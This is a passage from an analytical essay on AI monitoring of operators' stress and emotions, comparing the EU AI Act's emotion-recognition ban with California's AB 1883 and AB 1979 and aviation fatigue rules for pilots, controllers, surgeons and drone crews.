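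The Uber crash gives this view some support. The test car had a camera facing the driver, and investigators found that managers could have reviewed drivers' behaviour but rarely did. This made it hard for the company to argue that it could not have known about the problem. But only the driver faced criminal charges, so better evidence against an institution does not guarantee that anyone will act on it.

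Institutions can also use a machine to avoid blame. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) warns that military leaders may treat a machine's outputs as "moral insulation" and feel that it has authorised the violence. *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* describes an experiment in which people who involved an AI in deciding how much money to give somebody gave less, even though generous people were more likely to involve it. A commander could similarly treat a normal stress reading as permission to keep an exhausted crew at work.

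The argument for an institutional duty is strongest when a problem develops slowly and the institution can fix it. The air force can tell without a sensor that the operator is in the eighth hour of her shift. It can also see patterns that a single commander would miss. If most crews trigger alarms on about 4 of every 20 shifts and one crew does so on 12, the air force has good reason to find out why, even though the cause may be a hot room or faulty equipment. It could shorten that crew's shifts without knowing whether anyone was angry or afraid.

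How the air force responds to warnings will affect what it learns later. A committee that advised the FAA, the US aviation regulator, concluded that the best way to reduce the risks from pilots' mental health problems was to create an environment that encouraged pilots to report them. If operators hide their distress to protect their careers, the air force can claim ignorance again. A better rule would require it to offer rest without penalty after repeated warnings, and to record its reasons whenever it kept someone on duty.

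## What do current laws allow?

An air force could adopt that rule voluntarily. Laws in the European Union and California ban the use of AI to read employees' emotions in most workplaces, but they exclude much military work. The sensor operator therefore has less legal protection than a call centre worker.

### The EU's ban on reading workers' emotions

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act's preamble bases the ban on the weak science behind emotion recognition and on employers' power over their staff.

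The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* examines the ban and the European Commission's guidelines on it. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but they show how regulators are likely to apply the law.

According to the guidelines, the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, which includes a person's face, voice and pulse, and not inferences from what somebody writes. In the podcast experiment by El-Tawil et al., transcripts were a better guide to valence than voices, so the ban could leave an employer free to use the more accurate method.

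The preamble also separates emotions, such as anger and excitement, from physical states, such as pain and fatigue. It explicitly excludes accident-prevention systems that detect tiredness in professional pilots and drivers from the definition of emotion recognition.

Stress is harder to classify because it is partly a feeling and partly a bodily state. The guidelines say the medical and safety exception does not cover general monitoring of wellbeing, such as detecting stress or burnout. This implies that the ban covers such monitoring, since otherwise no exception would be needed. A developer might try to avoid the ban by calling the output "arousal" or "attitude", but the guidelines treat attitude as equivalent to emotion to prevent such relabelling. A system that predicted mistakes directly from brain waves, without estimating any emotion, would have a stronger case for falling outside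 the ban.

The safety exception covers threats to life and health but not theft, fraud or damage to property. The employer must show an explicit need, and the monitoring must be strictly necessary and limited in how long it lasts and how many people it covers. The employer can't use the data for anything else, so a hospital that monitored surgeons to protect patients could not consider the readings when deciding on promotions. The medical exception, for uses such as therapy, applies only to certified medical devices.

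### The EU's other rules

An emotion-recognition system that qualifies for an exception still counts as high-risk under the Act. Its developer must manage its risks, test its accuracy, keep logs and make human oversight possible. An employer must tell staff about the system before using it. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. The postponement does not affect the bans.

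A separate ban, in Article 5(1)(a), deals with steering. It covers AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The harm can be to someone else, so the ban could protect a surgeon's patient as well as the surgeon.

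Suppose a hospital secretly gave its surgeons a false signal of a slow heartbeat. That would be deceptive, but it would break this rule only if it was likely to lead to a harmful decision, such as a reassured surgeon ignoring bleeding. That likelihood would be hard to prove from a single operation, though a simulator trial could help. Openly suggesting that a surgeon take a slow breath would rarely break the rule, even if it calmed the surgeon just as much.

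The ban on manipulation also applies to systems that work from text. The ban on reading emotions would not cover a chatbot that inferred a clinician's mood from typed messages, but its maker could still break the law if the chatbot used that inference to manipulate the clinician into a harmful decision.

The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An air force could therefore use a false heartbeat on a drone crew without breaking the Act, although other laws might restrict it.

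### California's AB 1883

California's AB 1883 forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict an individual's emotional state, or to collect neural data. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) presents it as part of a package to protect workers. CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) reproduces the enacted text and earlier drafts.

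ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes the California law as a ban on predicting emotions from biometric data. The enacted text is broader because it defines a surveillance tool as one that collects almost any information about employees, including their communications. The law would therefore cover a system that inferred a nurse's mood from written messages, while the EU's ban on emotion recognition would not.

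The ban on neural data is broader. Neural data means information generated by measuring the activity of the brain or the rest of the nervous system, and not inferred from non-neural information. Readings from brain-wave sensors clearly fit this definition, even when they measure only workload or attention. An airline that used AI to track its pilots' engagement through such sensors could therefore break the law even if it didn't try to detect their emotions.

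Whether a wristband collects neural data is less clear. Skin conductance probably doesn't count, because the device measures sweat and only infers the activity of the nerves that control the sweat glands. An employer who uses it to estimate fear or anger is still subject to the ban on inferring emotions, which applies to any kind of data.

The law makes no exception for research or for employees who agree to the monitoring, so a California hospital that wanted to test an AI stress monitor on its staff could not rely on their consent alone.

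Lawmakers weakened the bill before it passed. An earlier draft covered independent contractors and banned tools capable of inferring emotions. The final version covers only employees and only tools used for that purpose, so an employer may own a camera that could detect anger but may not use it to do so. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*, which lists the association as an opponent, notes that amendments also removed workers' right to sue. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law instead.

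The penalty is up to $500 for each violation. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026) points out that the total will depend on whether violations are counted by employee, use or incident. A hospital that monitored 200 clinicians over 20 shifts each could owe up to $100,000 if violations were counted by clinician, or up to $2 million if they were counted by shift.

### Does California have a safety exception?

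Under one sentence in the law, an employer may still use such a tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the two banned uses. That sentence could allow a great deal of monitoring or almost none, depending on how it is interpreted.

On a broad reading of the bill, employers may use any surveillance tool to ensure safety, and the condition after "otherwise" applies only to tools used for other purposes. HR Dive and *California moves to bar AI emotion-reading tools at work* (Santiago, 2026) both summarised the bill this way. On a narrow reading, which Barnes & Thornburg adopted, the condition also applies to safety tools, so they are legal only if they don't infer emotions or collect neural data.

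The bill's history gives some support to both sides. In April 2026 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described a version that allowed safety tools only if they did not use AI to infer emotions. Lawmakers later deleted that condition, which suggests that they wanted to allow more. The official summary of the amended bill mentioned an exemption for tools used "to ensure safety", but the next summary mentioned only an exemption for federal work, although the sentence in the law itself had not changed.

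The narrow reading also makes the sentence redundant, because a law that bans two uses doesn't ban anything else. Courts usually try to give every part of a law some effect. But the broad reading could defeat the purpose of the law. The committee wanted to restrict practices it considered "particularly invasive and scientifically questionable", and a hospital, airline or warehouse could say that almost any monitoring improves safety. The wording slightly favours the broad reading, but a court could reasonably choose either, so an employer who relied on the broad one would take a considerable legal risk.

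### The exemption for federal work

AB 1883 exempts the development of aircraft for national airspace, and of products or services for defence, national security, military or space purposes. The exemption applies only if the employer reasonably needs the surveillance tool to comply with an applicable federal law, regulation or binding contract.

For example, a company developing a cockpit for the US Air Force could monitor its test pilots' emotions if its contract required that data, but it could not use the contract to justify monitoring its accountants. An airline that only flies passengers isn't developing an aircraft, so the exemption wouldn't cover its pilots.

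### The law on clinicians' judgement

Newsom signed AB 1979, on AI in health care, the same day. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026), hospitals and clinics must take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed professionals can exercise independent judgement whenever a decision-support system informs their care of a patient. Hospitals and clinics may not use AI alone to perform any clinical function that the law reserves for licensed professionals.

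This law protects against one problem Tretter describes, that staff find it hard to reject a machine's advice. If a hospital routinely dismissed a physician's objections because software had labelled the physician as stressed, the physician could argue that the hospital had taken away their independence.

The protection has limits, though. An earlier draft would have stopped hospitals from basing a clinical decision solely on a system's output. The final version requires only that professionals *retain the ability* to exercise their own judgement. A physician who was soothed into agreeing might technically have kept that ability, because they could have objected.

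### What aviation rules require

Aviation regulators mostly control fatigue by limiting working hours and relying on crew members to report problems. In the United States, the FAA's rules for passenger airlines set minimum rest periods and require pilots to state that they are fit before each flight. If a pilot reports being too tired, the airline may not let them continue. European rules also limit duty hours and forbid crew members to fly when unfit.

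After the Germanwings crash, the EU required airlines to assess pilots psychologically before they start flying for the airline, and to give them access to a support programme. Neither measure involves tracking a pilot's emotions in flight. For air traffic controllers, EU rules require employers to educate staff about stress and have a policy for managing it, but don't require wearable sensors.

In the United States, an airline's duty to stop a tired pilot from flying depends on what the pilot reports. The rule does not cover cases where a pilot reports being fit but a fatigue camera detects tiredness. An airline would need to decide how to handle these cases before using the camera, or it could accumulate a record of warnings that nobody had the authority to act on.

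### Four cases under the two laws

| Case | EU AI Act | California's AB 1883 |
|---|---|---|
| Cockpit fatigue camera | Outside the emotion ban if it detects only fatigue | Probably allowed |
| Stress wristband for air traffic controllers | Banned unless strictly necessary to protect life or health | Outside the law for federal controllers; otherwise depends on the safety clause |
| Voice-based burnout detection in a hospital | Banned | Banned on the narrow reading of the safety clause |
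| Stress monitor for a military drone crew | Outside the Act if its use is exclusively military | Outside the law for federal crews |

The fatigue camera is the easiest case. If it is a safety component of a certified aircraft, the EU leaves its technical requirements mainly to aviation law. Its legal position would change if it also labelled the pilot as irritable, because it would then be inferring an emotion. AB 1883 doesn't define "emotional state", so the term could arguably include exhaustion, but few people would count closing eyelids as an emotional state. A headband that detected the same fatigue from brain waves would collect neural data, and the airline would then need to rely on the safety clause.

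The controllers' wristband has a much better claim to the EU's safety exception than most stress monitors, because a controller's mistake could kill hundreds of people. But the employer would have to show why it needed the wristband rather than longer breaks or a second controller. Continuous monitoring of every controller would be hard to justify, especially if most alarms were false. A short trial at one busy position, with readings that only the controller could see, might be allowed.

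In the United States, the FAA employs most air traffic controllers, and a state generally can't regulate the federal government's own operations. But private companies run some smaller towers, and AB 1883 could apply to those in California. Its exemption for aircraft development would not cover them.

The guidelines give an example of monitoring that the EU's exception doesn't cover, and burnout detection fits it. Data protection law could also stop burnout detection. In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded calls, partly because employees depend on their employer and can't easily object.

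A Californian hospital might argue that detecting burnout ensures safety because burnt-out clinicians make more mistakes, but that argument would work only on the broad reading of AB 1883. Scoring voices can also be unfair to individuals. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) describes a Kaiser Permanente worker who answers patients' calls and has struggled with software that scores her empathy because her voice is hoarse. She is not an operator, but a burnout detector could misjudge a hoarse surgeon in the same way.

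Neither law covers the drone crew, but either could apply if the crew had a different employer. If a European police force used the same stress monitor on its own drone pilots, the AI Act would apply, because policing is not an exclusively military purpose. The California National Guard has flown armed drones and can serve under the governor's command or federal command. AB 1883 covers "all branches of state government", so it could arguably apply to a crew under state command if a court counted its members as employees.

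### Should safety and defence be exempt?

The main argument for a safety exception is that patients and passengers bear much of the risk when an operator is unfit. A total ban would protect a controller's privacy even when monitoring could prevent a collision. A ban would also make it harder to learn whether monitoring works, since researchers eventually need to test it on real operators. The EU's data protection authorities called AI that infers emotions "highly undesirable" but still wanted exceptions for specific health and research uses.

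Emotion recognition is no more reliable when lives are at stake, and a false alarm can do more harm in an operating theatre than in an office. Almost every mistake a surgeon makes could hurt someone, so a loose safety exception could allow hospitals to monitor surgeons all the time. Constant monitoring would also give surgeons a reason to hide their distress.

The EU deals with these objections better than California does. It requires employers to prove they need the monitoring, limits its extent and bars them from using the data for other purposes. California's safety clause has no such limits, so if interpreted broadly, it would let an employer collect data for safety and later use it against an employee. A separate law, SB 947, offers some protection. It bans employers from using AI to discipline or fire workers without human oversight and corroborating data, according to the California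 Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which co-sponsored both laws. But a manager could follow that rule and still use a stress score as part of the case for discipline or dismissal.

Defence exemptions have a different basis. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and California can't easily stop a company from doing what a federal contract requires. Armed forces also have reason to keep their systems away from civilian regulators, because an enemy who knew how a stress monitor worked could learn to trigger it. Soldiers already accept more medical checks and less privacy than most employees.

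These reasons are a better case for secrecy and separate oversight than for having no rules. A drone crew may find it harder than a nurse to refuse a wristband, and a mistake could kill someone who had no say in whether the crew wore it. The EU's exclusion also removes the ban on harmful manipulation, although an air force has no obvious need to deceive its own crews into harmful decisions. A government could keep the technical details secret and still write that ban into military regulations, and have an inspector outside the chain of command check the logs.
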